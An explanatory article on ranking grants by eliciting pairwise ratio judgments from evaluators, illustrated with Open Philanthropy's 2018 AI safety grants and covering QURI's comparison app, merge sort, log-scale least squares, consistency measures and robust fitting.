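# Ranking grants by relative value: asking evaluators how many times more one grant is worth than another

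## Why compare grants with each other instead of scoring each one?

Relative valuation ranks grants whose benefits can't be measured in an agreed common unit. Several evaluators compare the grants in pairs, stating how many times more valuable one is than the other, and a calculation combines their answers into a single scale. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, tried the method on research documents and then on grants meant to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. The benefits of those grants are remote, and nobody can observe them directly.

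Three of those grants, all from 2018, show the difficulty. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, spent $1,135,000 on a fellowship for doctoral students in AI. It also gave $400,000 to the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, for a series of seminars on AI policy, and $1,145,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on AI safety. The figures come from Nuño Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Suppose Open Philanthropy could have made only one of the three grants, or wants to know which kind to make more of.

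"Lives saved" works as a measure for a malaria programme because researchers can compare deaths in places with and without the programme. The AI grants are meant to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, so any estimate of lives saved would multiply a guess at the chance of the catastrophe by a guess at how much the grant changed that chance. "Papers produced" can be counted, but it suits only the Berkeley grant. The seminars would score zero, even if one of them changed how a congressional aide drafted a bill. The fellowship pays for people at the start of their careers, so most of its results may appear years later, and not as papers. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as one that starts a new field.

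Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and described the same problem from the funder's side in its announcement. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that businesses share the goal of profit, while philanthropy has no single measure of value. Some causes do have a natural measure, such as lead levels in a population for the funder's work on lead poisoning. When the goal is to lower the chance of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, the funder finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and "stack ranking" (sorting the options from best to worst). Grantmakers in such fields therefore already compare grants, and with relative valuation they would put numbers on those comparisons.

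Evaluators could instead score each grant out of ten. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) describes the problems food researchers had with such scores. Some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others used only part of it, and two tasters with similar spreads could still differ in their averages. The paper also quotes two food researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples shrank once tasters had a third, better sample beside them. Grant scores would have the same weakness. If the fellowship scored 8 and the seminars 4, nobody could infer that the fellowship was worth twice as much, because nothing fixes what a point is worth. A ratio between two named grants has a meaning that doesn't depend on a private scale, though the other grants on the list may still affect how evaluators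 compare the two.

### What a ratio adds to an ordering

In a ratio judgment, an evaluator estimates how many times as much one item is worth as another, giving a single number or a range, such as "the fellowship is worth 3 to 10 times as much as the seminars". An ordering shows only that the fellowship ranks above the seminars.

How much better one grant is than another matters most when the funder might choose the wrong one. If the better grant is worth 1.1 times the other, picking the worse one loses about 9% of the available value, and a long argument over the choice is hardly worth the staff time. If the better grant is worth 50 times the other, the same mistake loses 98%, even though a ranking would put the grants in the same order in both cases.

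Ratios also allow division by cost, which an ordering does not. The values below are invented; the costs are the real ones.

| Grant | Cost | Value (seminars = 1) | Value per dollar (seminars = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center seminars | $400,000 | 1 | 1 |
| AI fellowship | $1,135,000 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Berkeley research | $1,145,000 | 6 | 2.1 |

The fellowship beats the seminars on total value and loses to them per dollar, because it cost 2.84 times as much and delivered only twice the benefit. (This is an average over the whole grant. What another $100,000 would achieve is a separate matter.)

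In the table, the seminars are the reference item, so their value is set at 1 and the other values are multiples of it. Choosing a different reference item would multiply every value by the same number and leave the ratios unchanged. The values therefore form a ratio scale, in which only the unit is arbitrary. The order alone gives much less information, since values of 1, 2 and 6 produce the same order as values of 1, 2 and 6,000.

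A ratio scale needs a real zero. Sempere meant zero to represent a grant that had no further effect on the world, ignoring what else the money could have bought. Harmful grants fall below zero, and the method works poorly for them because "five times as valuable" has no clear meaning when one of the two grants made things worse.

### Reading "3 to 10 times"

Grants may differ in value by factors of hundreds or thousands, so the method uses multiplication instead of addition. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Each of these steps is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. If A is worth 10 times B and B is worth 10 times C, then A is two steps above C and is worth 100 times as much.

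The geometric mean is an average taken on the log scale; for two numbers, it is the square root of their product. Suppose one evaluator judges A to be worth 10 times B, and another judges B to be worth 10 times A. Written as A over B, their answers are 10 and 0.1, and the ordinary average is 5.05, which implies that A is worth about five times B. Written as B over A, the answers are 0.1 and 10, and the ordinary average is again 5.05, which now implies that B is worth about five times A. The geometric mean is 1 either way, so A and B tie, which is sensible when the two opinions are exactly opposite.

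A range such as "3 to 10" is a 90% interval, meaning the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that it contains the true figure. To calculate with it, Sempere treated it as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the figure follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends, about 5.5, with a 5% chance that the figure is below 3 and a 5% chance that it is above 10. The mean is a little higher, about 5.9, because large values pull it up further than small ones pull it down. The difference hardly matters for a narrow range, but for "1 to 100" the median is 10 and the mean is about 27, so it matters which one an evaluator has in mind.

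Relative values are easy to adjust for cost. Dividing "3 to 10" by the cost ratio of 2.84 gives roughly 1.1 to 3.5, so the fellowship is very probably worth more per dollar than the seminars. An answer of "1 to 10" would give 0.35 to 3.5, so either grant could be worth more per dollar.

Evaluators estimate a grant's counterfactual value, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If a project produced 10 units of benefit but had an 80% chance of finding the same money elsewhere, the grant's counterfactual value is about 2. Sempere therefore asked for the value of the grants, not of the projects, and pointed out that when a project has other willing backers, most of a grant's value may come from the influence the funder gained or the field the grant helped start. When a project needs two funders, each can claim the project's full value, so the same benefit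 is counted twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoids this double counting, but Sempere judged it too much trouble to estimate.

Ex post value is value judged after the outcome is at least partly known, rather than the value a funder could have expected beforehand. Sempere chose it because reconstructing a past expectation is harder and invites hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once it has happened. But a grant with a one-in-twenty chance of a huge success will usually have an ex post value near zero, even though it may have been a good bet. A funder can therefore use an ex post ranking to see which grants worked, but it is a poor way to grade the person who picked them.

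### Who tried it, and what they built on

Ozzie Gooen suggested one reason to prefer ratios, which is that they might hold steadier than absolute estimates when people change their minds about the right unit. He was an evaluator in the trials, which Sempere designed and ran. Gooen also founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, QURI was founded in 2019 to study forecasting and epistemics, roughly how people form and correct their beliefs. Foresight Institute's short profile *Ozzie Gooen* adds that QURI makes software as well as writing research. The material for the second trial came from Open Philanthropy, which had been funding AI safety since 2015, mostly with money from Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

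Judging things in pairs is much older than any of these organisations. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to build a scale from judges who say only "better" or "worse" about, for example, two specimens of handwriting. The more often judges prefer one specimen to the other, the further apart the two are on the scale. In the simplest version, a 76% preference puts them about one unit apart, where the unit is the spread in people's impressions of a single specimen. In 1952 Henry Scheffé contributed a statistical analysis for graded comparisons, which Huber and Holbrook (1982), in *Estimating Temporal Trends in Preferences Measured by Graded Paired Comparisons*, define as comparisons where the respondent gives both a preference and its strength. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, works through a typical case in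 which 30 secretaries compared five typewriter ribbons on seven steps, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. For one pair, 12 of them chose "strong" and 13 "moderate" in favour of the same ribbon. Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, a method for weighing options and criteria in a decision, introduced explicit ratios. In Saaty (1977), *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, people say which of two items has more of some property and rate the difference from 1 for equal to 9 for the most extreme, and the method derives a set of weights from their answers. Wedley (2017), in *Saaty 1977*, calls that article the first comprehensive publication of the ideas behind the method.

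Thurstone's approach needs judges who sometimes disagree or change their minds, which is a serious limitation for ranking grants. When everyone prefers the same grant every time, the formula gives no finite distance, and a grant worth ten times another looks the same as one worth a thousand times as much. Even when judges do disagree, the distance measures how rarely they confuse two grants, not how many times better one is. Graded comparisons add strength of feeling, but "strongly preferred" is not a multiple, so evaluators can't divide it by a grant's cost. Saaty's ratios come closest to what QURI wanted, but they stop at 9, which is awkward for items that lie far apart. Saaty's remedy was to sort such items into groups and link the groups through a shared member. QURI let its evaluators enter any multiple.

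### Reliability and validity

A ranking built this way can be unreliable or invalid. It is reliable to the extent that repeating the exercise with other questions, on other occasions or with other evaluators gives a similar result. Thurstone assumed that the same observer judges the same pair differently at different times. The order within a pair can also affect the judgment. Huber and Holbrook played 16 jazz recordings in pairs to 32 listeners, and in three of their four groups found a small but statistically significant bias towards whichever recording came second.

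Asking for ratios can reveal some of an evaluator's unreliability, because the answers can be checked against each other. An evaluator who judges A to be worth 2 times B, and B to be worth 5 times C, should put A at 10 times C. If the answer is 40, the judgments are inconsistent by a factor of four. This check doesn't measure disagreement between evaluators, since an evaluator can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with everyone else. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of his 1927 scale "frankly subjective" but stressed that it allows formal checks of internal consistency, and the same is true of ratio judgments.

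Validity is how close the result is to the true value of the items. Saaty warned that a good scale needs consistency but that consistency is not enough, because consistent judgments may still match reality poorly. He therefore tested the method where the answer was known. One test used pairwise judgments of how far six cities are from Philadelphia. The result put Tokyo 14.7 times as far away as Montreal, while the true figure is 18.6. That is decent given that no single judgment could exceed 9, but the true values of grants are not known, so a ranking of them cannot be checked this way. Agreement among evaluators is only a partial substitute. Sempere considered it a weak, positive sign of accuracy, since people may converge because they have learned the same facts or because of social pressure.

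Saaty's mathematics also reveals an error that consistency checks can't catch. Suppose an evaluator perceives every ratio as its square root, so that 4 becomes 2, 25 becomes 5 and 100 becomes 10. The answers still multiply together correctly, since 2 times 5 is 10, and the order of the grants is right, but the conclusions about cost are wrong. A fellowship worth 4 times as much as the seminars, at 2.84 times the price, is the better buy, but this evaluator reports a ratio of 2, which makes it look like the worse one. Psychologists have found distortions of this general kind in judgments of loudness and electric shock. Saaty expected none where people judge from knowledge instead of their senses, and the city distances roughly support this, with only mild compression between the nearest city and the farthest.

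## What exactly is each evaluator asked?

QURI's evaluators gave most of their ratio judgments through the utility function extractor, a small web application that Sempere wrote in 2021. (A utility function gives each item a number for its value.) The app shows two items and asks how much more valuable the first is than the second. The evaluator enters a multiple, such as 10, or 0.01 if the first item is worth far less. The app then picks the next pair.

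An early demonstration compared Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory with Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The sample answer was about 50, meaning the user would be indifferent between Shannon's paper and 50 books as valuable as Kahneman's.

At first the evaluator set the multiple with a slider on a log scale, which could cover several orders of magnitude. Sempere worried that the ends of the slider might pull answers towards them. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reported the app's first trial, on fifteen research documents. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Commenting on that trial, Hauke Hillebrandt suggested offering only a few fixed answers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100 times. That would be quicker, but too coarse for close comparisons. An evaluator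 who thinks the fellowship was worth 3 times as much as the seminars, at 2.84 times the cost, would have to pick 2 or 5, and the two answers lead to opposite conclusions about which grant was worth more per dollar.

### How merge sort picks the pairs

Nine grants make 36 possible pairs and fifteen documents make 105. Evaluators compare only some of these pairs because the app uses merge sort, a standard way to sort a list, which needs at most 21 comparisons for nine items and 45 for fifteen. For 100 items, it would need at most 573 of the 4,950 possible comparisons.

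Merge sort breaks the list into single items and joins them into longer and longer ordered lists. The evaluator gets a question only when the next item in the merged list isn't yet known. Take four of the 2018 grants: the Wilson Center seminars, the AI fellowship, the Berkeley research and general support for Ought, a research nonprofit. Suppose an evaluator answers as follows.

1. The fellowship is worth 2 times the seminars. The first short list is seminars, fellowship.
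2. Berkeley is worth 5 times Ought. The second short list is Ought, Berkeley.
3. The app compares the bottom of each list. Ought is worth 3 times the seminars, so the seminars go last.
4. The next candidates are the fellowship and Ought. Ought is worth 4 times the fellowship, so the fellowship goes second from last.

The first list is now empty, and the order is settled after four questions out of a possible six. The sort used only which grant the evaluator judged more valuable in each comparison. The app also stores the multiples, which can be inconsistent. Here, the evaluator's direct answer makes Ought worth 3 times as much as the seminars, but multiplying two other answers (4 times 2) makes it worth 8 times as much. *Utility Tools*, the code package for processing the app's results, has separate functions for sorting the items, finding such chains of answers and combining them into a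 scale.

So merge sort can expose conflicts of size. It can't expose a circular preference, in which an evaluator puts A above B, B above C and C above A, because the evaluator is never asked a question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Sempere counted this as an advantage, since the app always ends with a clean order. But if an evaluator's preferences are circular, the order depends on which pair is compared first. If the app starts with B against C, the next comparison is A against C, which puts A at the bottom and leaves B at the top. If it starts with C against A, the next comparison is B against A, which puts B at the bottom. The output doesn't show that the preferences were circular, and the evaluator can't add the missing comparison because the app takes no more once the sort is complete.

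Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, sees no statistical reason to avoid questions that form a circle, such as comparing A with B, B with C, and C with A. A statistical fit can estimate every item's value as long as the questions connect all the items, directly or through a chain. Asking about the same pair twice does no harm either, provided that some time passes between the two questions and the model accounts for the answers being related. The only reason Moss finds to avoid circles is that evaluators may feel they have to be consistent.

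Moss advises evaluators not to try to be consistent. To do so, they must remember or write down their earlier answers and work out what the next one ought to be. Their later answers then depend on the earlier ones, and therefore on the order of the questions, when each should be a fresh measurement of the same underlying opinion. Gavin Leech, one of the six evaluators in the first trial, paid particular attention to consistency, and Sempere described his answers as generally consistent. If Moss is right, that may reflect how carefully Leech kept track of his answers more than how firmly he held his opinions.

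Moss's advice makes most sense for the first round of answers. Sempere also proposed that evaluators later review where their answers conflict and adjust their numbers, which could well improve the estimates. The organiser can do both by keeping the original answers, because only those can show how noisy the evaluator was.

Other designers of comparison tools doubt that evaluators should give multiples at all. In *Resorting Media Ratings*, Gwern describes a program that assumes comparisons are noisy and infers ratings from them with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on their ratings. Gasquez, in *Pairwise Comparisons*, advises against asking how much better one item is, arguing that the answers depend on the order of the questions and require knowledge of the whole field. The second objection has some force here. Someone who has seen only two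 of the nine grants may be able to say which is better, yet have little idea whether the gap is large compared with others on the list. But a plain preference doesn't give a funder a number to divide by a grant's cost. A compromise would be to ask for multiples on some pairs and a plain preference on the rest, which would be less tiring and would still set the scale.

### Reference items, trees and 100 points

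Comparing every grant with one reference item would be simpler still, and would take only eight questions for nine grants. Sempere decided against this for the app because the results might depend on the reference item chosen, and because each grant would have only one answer, with nothing to check it against.

For the trial on the 2018 grants, he did add a format that comes close to it, a tree of comparisons. The grants went into five groups: abstract alignment research, alignment research closer to current systems, AI governance, attempts to gain influence, and attempts to clarify the strategic picture. Within each group, one grant was the reference item, and the evaluator expressed the value of the others as multiples of its value. The evaluator then compared the five reference grants with a larger item, one year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

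In one filled-in version of the tree, the Wilson Center seminars are worth 0.01 to 0.4 times the Berkeley grant, the reference item for the influence group. The Berkeley grant is worth 0.005 to 0.5 of a Christiano year. Multiplying the middles of the two ranges on the log scale values the $400,000 seminar grant at about 0.003 of a Christiano year, or roughly one day of his work. If the errors in the two judgments are independent, the 90% interval runs from an hour or two to about three weeks.

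The tree needs nine answers, while the extractor may need 21, and evaluators can focus mostly on grants of the same kind. The tree's relative values can also be converted to an absolute unit. One participant estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) by 0.03%, which gives every grant on the tree a value in that unit. But only one chain of answers connects any two grants, so the tree can't reveal inconsistent answers. A mistake near the top also affects the grants below it. For example, an evaluator who rates the Berkeley grant ten times too low against the Christiano year will rate the seminars and the fellowship ten times too low as well.

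In the third format, evaluators divide about 100 points among all the grants. The points express ratios: if Berkeley gets 60 and the fellowship 20, Berkeley is worth three times as much. Evaluators see the whole list while they decide, which partly meets Gasquez's objection, and the numbers can't contradict each other. The format works less well for grants worth far less than the best one. If the best grant has 60 points, a grant worth a thousandth as much should get 0.06, but people who think in whole points will give it 1 or 0. A score of 1 overstates its value more than sixteenfold, and a score of 0 makes it worthless. Sempere used this format for the last round of the grants trial, and some participants found it less painful than comparing pairs.

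### What counts as value

Evaluators need to know what they are estimating, whichever format they use. In the first trial, Sempere left "value" largely undefined and reported afterwards that some participants were unsure whether it meant counterfactual value, total value or a Shapley share of the credit. For the grants trial, he asked for "the probability distribution of the relative ex-post counterfactual values of Open Philanthropy's grants", a definition in which nearly every word can change the answer.

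Evaluators can be asked to compare two projects or the grants that funded them, and the order can reverse if other funders might have supported one of the projects. If a research project produced five times the benefit of a seminar series, but had a 90% chance of being funded by someone else while the seminars had no other likely backer, the research grant is worth only half as much as the seminar grant.

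**Counterfactual or total value.** A project's results can also be replaceable. Moss points out that it is hard to say how soon someone else would have invented information theory without Shannon, and that only some evaluators take this into account. If the theory was equally useful in each of its first 75 years and someone else would have published it five years later, the total value of Shannon's paper over those 75 years is 15 times its counterfactual value.

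**Realised or expected value.** Before the outcome is known, a grant with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value is worth twice as much as one certain to produce 5. Afterwards, it is worth either nothing or 20 times as much. Asking for ex post value (value judged after the fact) doesn't fully settle which answer to give, because much of a grant's effect may still lie ahead four years later. The evaluator can then report either an average over the possible outcomes or a range of them. Sempere did not remember making clear which he wanted.

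Evaluators should compare the grants' total value and leave the adjustment for cost to the organiser. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 and gave Stanford $100,000 for research on the security of machine learning. An evaluator who thinks the Ought grant was worth 4 times as much as the Stanford grant should answer 4. The organiser then divides by the cost ratio of 5.25 to get the ratio of value per dollar, 0.76. If the evaluator has already adjusted for cost and answers 0.76, dividing again gives about 0.15, which makes the Ought grant look about five times less cost-effective than it should.

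Even a precisely defined question can be very hard to answer. Linch Zhang, another evaluator in the first trial, commented that he had little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether something specific happened, such as one funder making a better decision after reading a report.

A later survey shows how much one loosely worded item can affect the answers. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme. He discarded 11 of the 61 responses, mostly because people had failed a comprehension question. Typical answers made an improvement of 5 percentage points in American AI policy worth about the same as 32.5 good makers of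 explanatory videos. One commenter found this absurdly low, given the power of the American government. Another thought the videos would easily do more, because the government's relevant competence was close to zero and 5% of that would be very little. The second commenter blamed the definition of "5%" and expected almost any clarification to change the estimates drastically, but still leaned towards the videos after seeing the survey's fuller definition. Better wording would have removed one source of disagreement here, but not the disagreement about how much such videos achieve.

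### A single number or a range

The first version of the extractor accepted only single numbers, mainly because ranges were harder to program. After the trial on research documents, Sempere also let evaluators enter ranges such as "1 to 10", using Squiggle, QURI's programming language for probability distributions. In the grants trial, one evaluator gave that range for the Wilson Center seminars compared with the Stanford research. The evaluator explained that the seminars no longer seemed to be running and that nothing substantial seemed to have come of the Stanford work.

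One reader of the grants trial argued that Sempere should have asked for single estimates of expected value, which were mostly what this reader had looked at. The reader said that ranges take evaluators and analysts longer to work with, leave more room for error and are easier to misread. The more serious complaint was that nobody could be sure what the ranges meant. For example, an evaluator who thinks a research direction has an 80% chance of being misguided and useless, and a 20% chance of being sound, might not know whether to scale the whole estimate down to a fifth or give a much wider range with most of the probability near zero.

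Say the work has a 20% chance of being worth 10 times as much as the seminars, if the direction is sound, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 2 times that of the seminars, but its realised value is either 0 or 10 times, with a median of 0. One evaluator might enter "1 to 4", meaning "about 2, though I'm unsure of my own estimate", while another with identical beliefs enters "0 to 10", meaning the range of possible outcomes. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the second evaluator was less certain. The second answer also can't describe a lognormal distribution, which can't include zero.

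Sempere replied that evaluators who are thinking of the outcomes can enter a mixture, here an 80% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of 10, and that anyone who wants the expected value can take its average. He conceded that ranges are harder to learn, but argued that they show disagreements that single numbers hide. If one evaluator is sure that the research is worth 2 and another holds the 80/20 view, both will answer "2" when asked for a single number, even though they disagree about whether the research works at all.

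Ranges also allow value-of-information calculations, which estimate how much a funder would gain by finding something out before deciding. Suppose the alternative is a grant that is certain to be worth 3. The grant being evaluated has an expected value of 2, so the funder should choose the alternative. But if a review could first establish whether the research direction is sound, the funder would get 10 in the 20% of cases where it is and 3 in the rest, an average of 4.4. The review is therefore worth up to 1.4 times the value of the seminars. If the evaluator is sure the grant is worth 2, the review is worth nothing. The calculation needs the range of outcomes, so it can't use an answer like "1 to 4" from someone who has already averaged them. The critic accepted that ranges are sometimes worth having, but suggested a clearer question to ask before a grant is made: "What single value will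 you put on this grant afterwards, and how uncertain are you about that number?"

Moss gives a method for using ranges but isn't sure that they are worth asking for. An analyst can learn something about uncertainty from single numbers, because an evaluator's answers tend to be less consistent when an item is hard to judge. This helps the analyst decide how far to trust the judgments, but it doesn't reveal the odds that a grant achieved nothing, since an evaluator who holds the 80/20 view and always answers "2" looks perfectly consistent. If the aim is only to rank past grants, single estimates of expected value are probably enough, and they save the evaluators much work. A funder deciding what to investigate next needs the ranges, and should specify that they describe possible outcomes.

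## How do one evaluator's conflicting ratios become a single scale?

Suppose an evaluator judges grant A to be worth 4 times grant B, B to be worth 5 times grant C, and A to be worth 50 times C. The first two ratios imply that A is worth 20 times C, so the third conflicts with them by a factor of 2.5. An evaluator could easily give these conflicting answers in QURI's app if it showed B and C first, then A and C, and finally A and B. No three values match all three answers, so the organiser needs a rule for choosing values that come close.

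*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares such answers to exchange rates. Someone trading grants at this evaluator's rates could exchange one A for 50 C, the 50 C for 10 B, and the 10 B for 2.5 A. If the answers were consistent, the trader would end up with exactly one A.

### Averaging the chains

Sempere built the scales in the first trial by averaging chains of answers. He chose a reference item and, for each other item, found every chain leading to the reference item in which value only rises or only falls. He multiplied the ratios along each chain and took the geometric mean of the products.

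With C as the reference item, two chains connect A to C. The direct answer gives 50 and the route through B gives 4 times 5, or 20, so A's value is their geometric mean, 31.6. B's value is its direct answer, 5, because the route from B to C through A goes up before it comes down and is therefore excluded. This makes A worth 6.3 times B. But with A as the reference item, the only steady chain between A and B is the direct answer, which makes A worth 4 times B.

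| Reference item | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6.3 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| A | 4.0 | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| B | 4.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The choice of reference item should only change the unit, but here it changes the ratios, and it can even change the order of the grants. Suppose the evaluator had said that A is worth 1.2 times B, B is worth 10 times C, and A is worth 3 times C. If C is the reference item and has a value of 1, A gets 3 and B gets 10, so B ranks above A. If A is the reference item, A ranks above B.

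Part of the problem is that the rule ignores some answers. When B is the reference item, the direct comparison of A with C isn't part of any steady chain to B, so the evaluator could have answered 50 or 5,000 without changing the result.

The rule also gives long and short chains the same weight, even though each added answer brings another error. In Sempere's example, a chain of three answers gives 60, a chain of two gives 20 and a direct answer gives 25, and the geometric mean is about 31. If the errors are independent and equally large on the log scale, the chain of three should get a third of the direct answer's weight and the chain of two should get half, which makes the weighted geometric mean 27.6. In a longer list, many chains also share the same answer, so one mistake can enter the average several times.

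### Least squares on the log scale

Moss treats each answer as a noisy measurement of a ratio between two underlying values. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log(stated ratio of i to j) = b_i − b_j + error

Here b_i is the logarithm of item i's value. The organiser chooses the values of b that minimise the sum of the squared errors. This is ordinary linear regression, which a commenter on Sempere's first trial suggested. Scheffé analysed graded comparisons in much the same way. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, trace the least-squares problem back to Thurstone.

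In the example, the natural logarithms of 4, 5 and 50 are 1.386, 1.609 and 3.912. The first two add up to 2.996, which leaves a gap of 0.916, the logarithm of 2.5. The sum of squares is smallest when the three answers share this gap equally, so each moves by 0.305, or a factor of 1.36. The two low answers go up and the high one comes down:

- A is worth 5.4 times B, instead of 4.
- B is worth 6.8 times C, instead of 5.
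- A is worth 36.8 times C, instead of 50.

These ratios multiply correctly, apart from rounding. They are also the same whichever item has the value 1, because the equation contains only differences between the b's, which don't change when a constant is added to every b.

When the evaluator has compared every pair, the calculation needs no regression software. Each item's value is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the items, including a 1 for itself. A gets the cube root of 1 × 4 × 50, which is 5.85, and C gets the cube root of 1/50 × 1/5 × 1, which is 0.159. Dividing A's value by C's gives 36.8 again.

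Least squares is closer to Sempere's method than it looks. Bozóki and Tsyganok proved that it also amounts to averaging, but over spanning trees instead of chains. A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that connects all the items with none to spare, so it can't contain a conflict. The example has three of them, each leaving out one answer. With C set to 1, they give these values:

| Answer left out | A | B |
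|---|---|---|
| A over C (50) | 20 | 5 |
| B over C (5) | 50 | 12.5 |
| A over B (4) | 50 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 36.8 | 6.8 |

The direct answer of 50 determines A's value in two of the three trees, so it gets twice the weight of the chain through B. This is the right proportion because the chain combines the errors of two answers, while the direct answer has only one error.

Like Sempere's chains, least squares can overrule an evaluator on the order of two items. With the answers 1.2, 10 and 3, it puts A at 0.76 times B, although the evaluator said A was slightly better and merge sort would have listed A first. In *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, Csató and Bozóki (2026) call this an ordinal violation and warn that the evaluator may refuse to accept the result. That would be understandable, but the other two answers favour B by a wide margin, since B is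 10 times C and A is only 3 times C. An organiser who finds such a reversal could show the evaluator all three answers and ask which one looks wrong.

The method gives a unique scale only if some chain of comparisons connects each item to every other. Suppose an evaluator says only that A is worth 4 times B and that D is worth 3 times E. These answers don't show how A and B compare with D and E. Values of 4, 1, 3 and 1 for A, B, D and E fit the answers perfectly, but so do 4,000, 1,000, 3 and 1, because multiplying both A and B by 1,000 doesn't change their ratio.

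Once the comparisons link all the items, directly or indirectly, there is exactly one solution, apart from the choice of unit, however many pairs the evaluator skipped. Csató and Bozóki describe a ranking of 149 chess teams at an Olympiad where only 7.3% of the possible pairs had met. Merge sort always links all the items, because it compares each one with its neighbours in the final order.

Putting grants on a single scale takes at least one fewer comparison than there are grants, and each additional comparison provides a check on the others. Sempere's tree had no additional comparisons. Merge sort uses up to 21 comparisons for nine grants, which is up to 13 more than the eight needed. If only one comparison connects a group of grants to the rest, checks within that group can't reveal an error in it.

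### Measuring the inconsistency

Moss measures an evaluator's inconsistency by the residual standard deviation, which estimates the typical size of the errors on the log scale. To calculate it, square the gap between each answer and its fitted ratio, add up the squares, divide by the number of checks and take the square root. In the three-grant example, each gap is 0.305, so the squares add up to 0.28. There is only one check, so the residual standard deviation is the square root of 0.28, or 0.53.

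Taking the exponential of that number turns it into a factor. Here it is 1.7, so a typical answer is too high or too low by a factor of 1.7. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, about two thirds of the answers lie within that factor of the evaluator's underlying opinion, and 95% lie within a factor of 2.8. Someone who really thinks that one grant is worth 10 times another would answer between about 6 and 17 two times out of three. (With logarithms to base ten, the same inconsistency is 0.23, or roughly a quarter of an order of magnitude, so a score means little unless its author gives the base.)

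Each answer misses the fitted scale by a factor of 1.36, but the typical error is larger, because least squares fits the scale as closely as possible to the answers. Dividing by the number of checks instead of the number of answers corrects for this.

One check gives a very poor estimate, though. The 90% confidence interval for this evaluator's typical error runs from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of more than 4,000. Gavin Leech gave 36 answers on fifteen documents in the first trial, which leaves 22 checks. With that many, a measured factor of 1.7 would have an interval of about 1.5 to 2.0. (Most of the evaluators in that trial had typical errors of 2.4 to 2.8.)

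More questions make the scale more precise, because independent errors partly cancel, but they don't make the evaluator more consistent.

A single number also doesn't show where the conflicts are. Jiang and colleagues split the inconsistency into a local part, from triangles like A, B and C, and a global part, from longer loops of comparisons that contain no triangle. If nearly all of it is local, they suggest trusting the broad ranking but not the order of close neighbours. Their example is a panel of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A funder whose comparisons followed this pattern could safely separate the top of the list from the bottom, but couldn't rely on the order of the fourth and fifth grants.

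Using one residual standard deviation for every comparison also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Comparing two similar research grants may be much easier than comparing either with a seminar series. Moss suggests giving each item its own error, so that the variance of an answer is the sum of the two items' variances. Comparisons involving a hard-to-judge item would then be less certain. This seems more realistic, but it requires estimating one more number for each item, which is hard to do with a few dozen answers.

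### Wild answers

Squaring the errors gives large ones a lot of influence, so an evaluator who types two extra zeros can distort the whole scale. Moss recommended robust regression after finding that a few extreme answers had inflated one evaluator's inconsistency score.

Robust methods can identify an outlier only if there are enough answers. The three-grant example has too few, because changing any one of the three answers by a factor of 2.5 would remove the conflict. Suppose the evaluator also compares a fourth grant, D, with the others, and says that A is worth 10 times D, B is worth 2.5 times D, and D is worth twice C. These answers agree with the 4 and the 5, and together the five imply that A is worth 20 times C, which makes the answer of 50 the outlier.

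Least squares still gives a compromise between the conflicting answers, with A at 31.6 times C. Least absolute deviations, which Jiang and colleagues discuss as a more robust alternative, minimises the sum of the absolute errors rather than the squared errors. It fits five of the answers exactly, leaves one large error on the sixth, and puts A at 20 times C.

Huber loss lies between the two. It squares small errors, but beyond a chosen threshold the penalty grows linearly. An answer past the threshold still affects the scale, but no more than one at the threshold. The table shows A's value as a multiple of C, with the threshold at a factor of 1.35.

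| Evaluator's answer for A over C | Least squares | Huber loss | Least absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.6 | 27 | 20 |
| 2,000 (a slip for 20) | 200 | 27 | 20 |

Huber loss is a sensible default for this kind of data because it treats ordinary noise much as least squares does and limits the effect of a mistake. But like other robust methods, it also discounts outliers that aren't mistakes. The evaluator may have remembered something important about A while comparing it with C, which would make the 50 the best-informed of the six answers.

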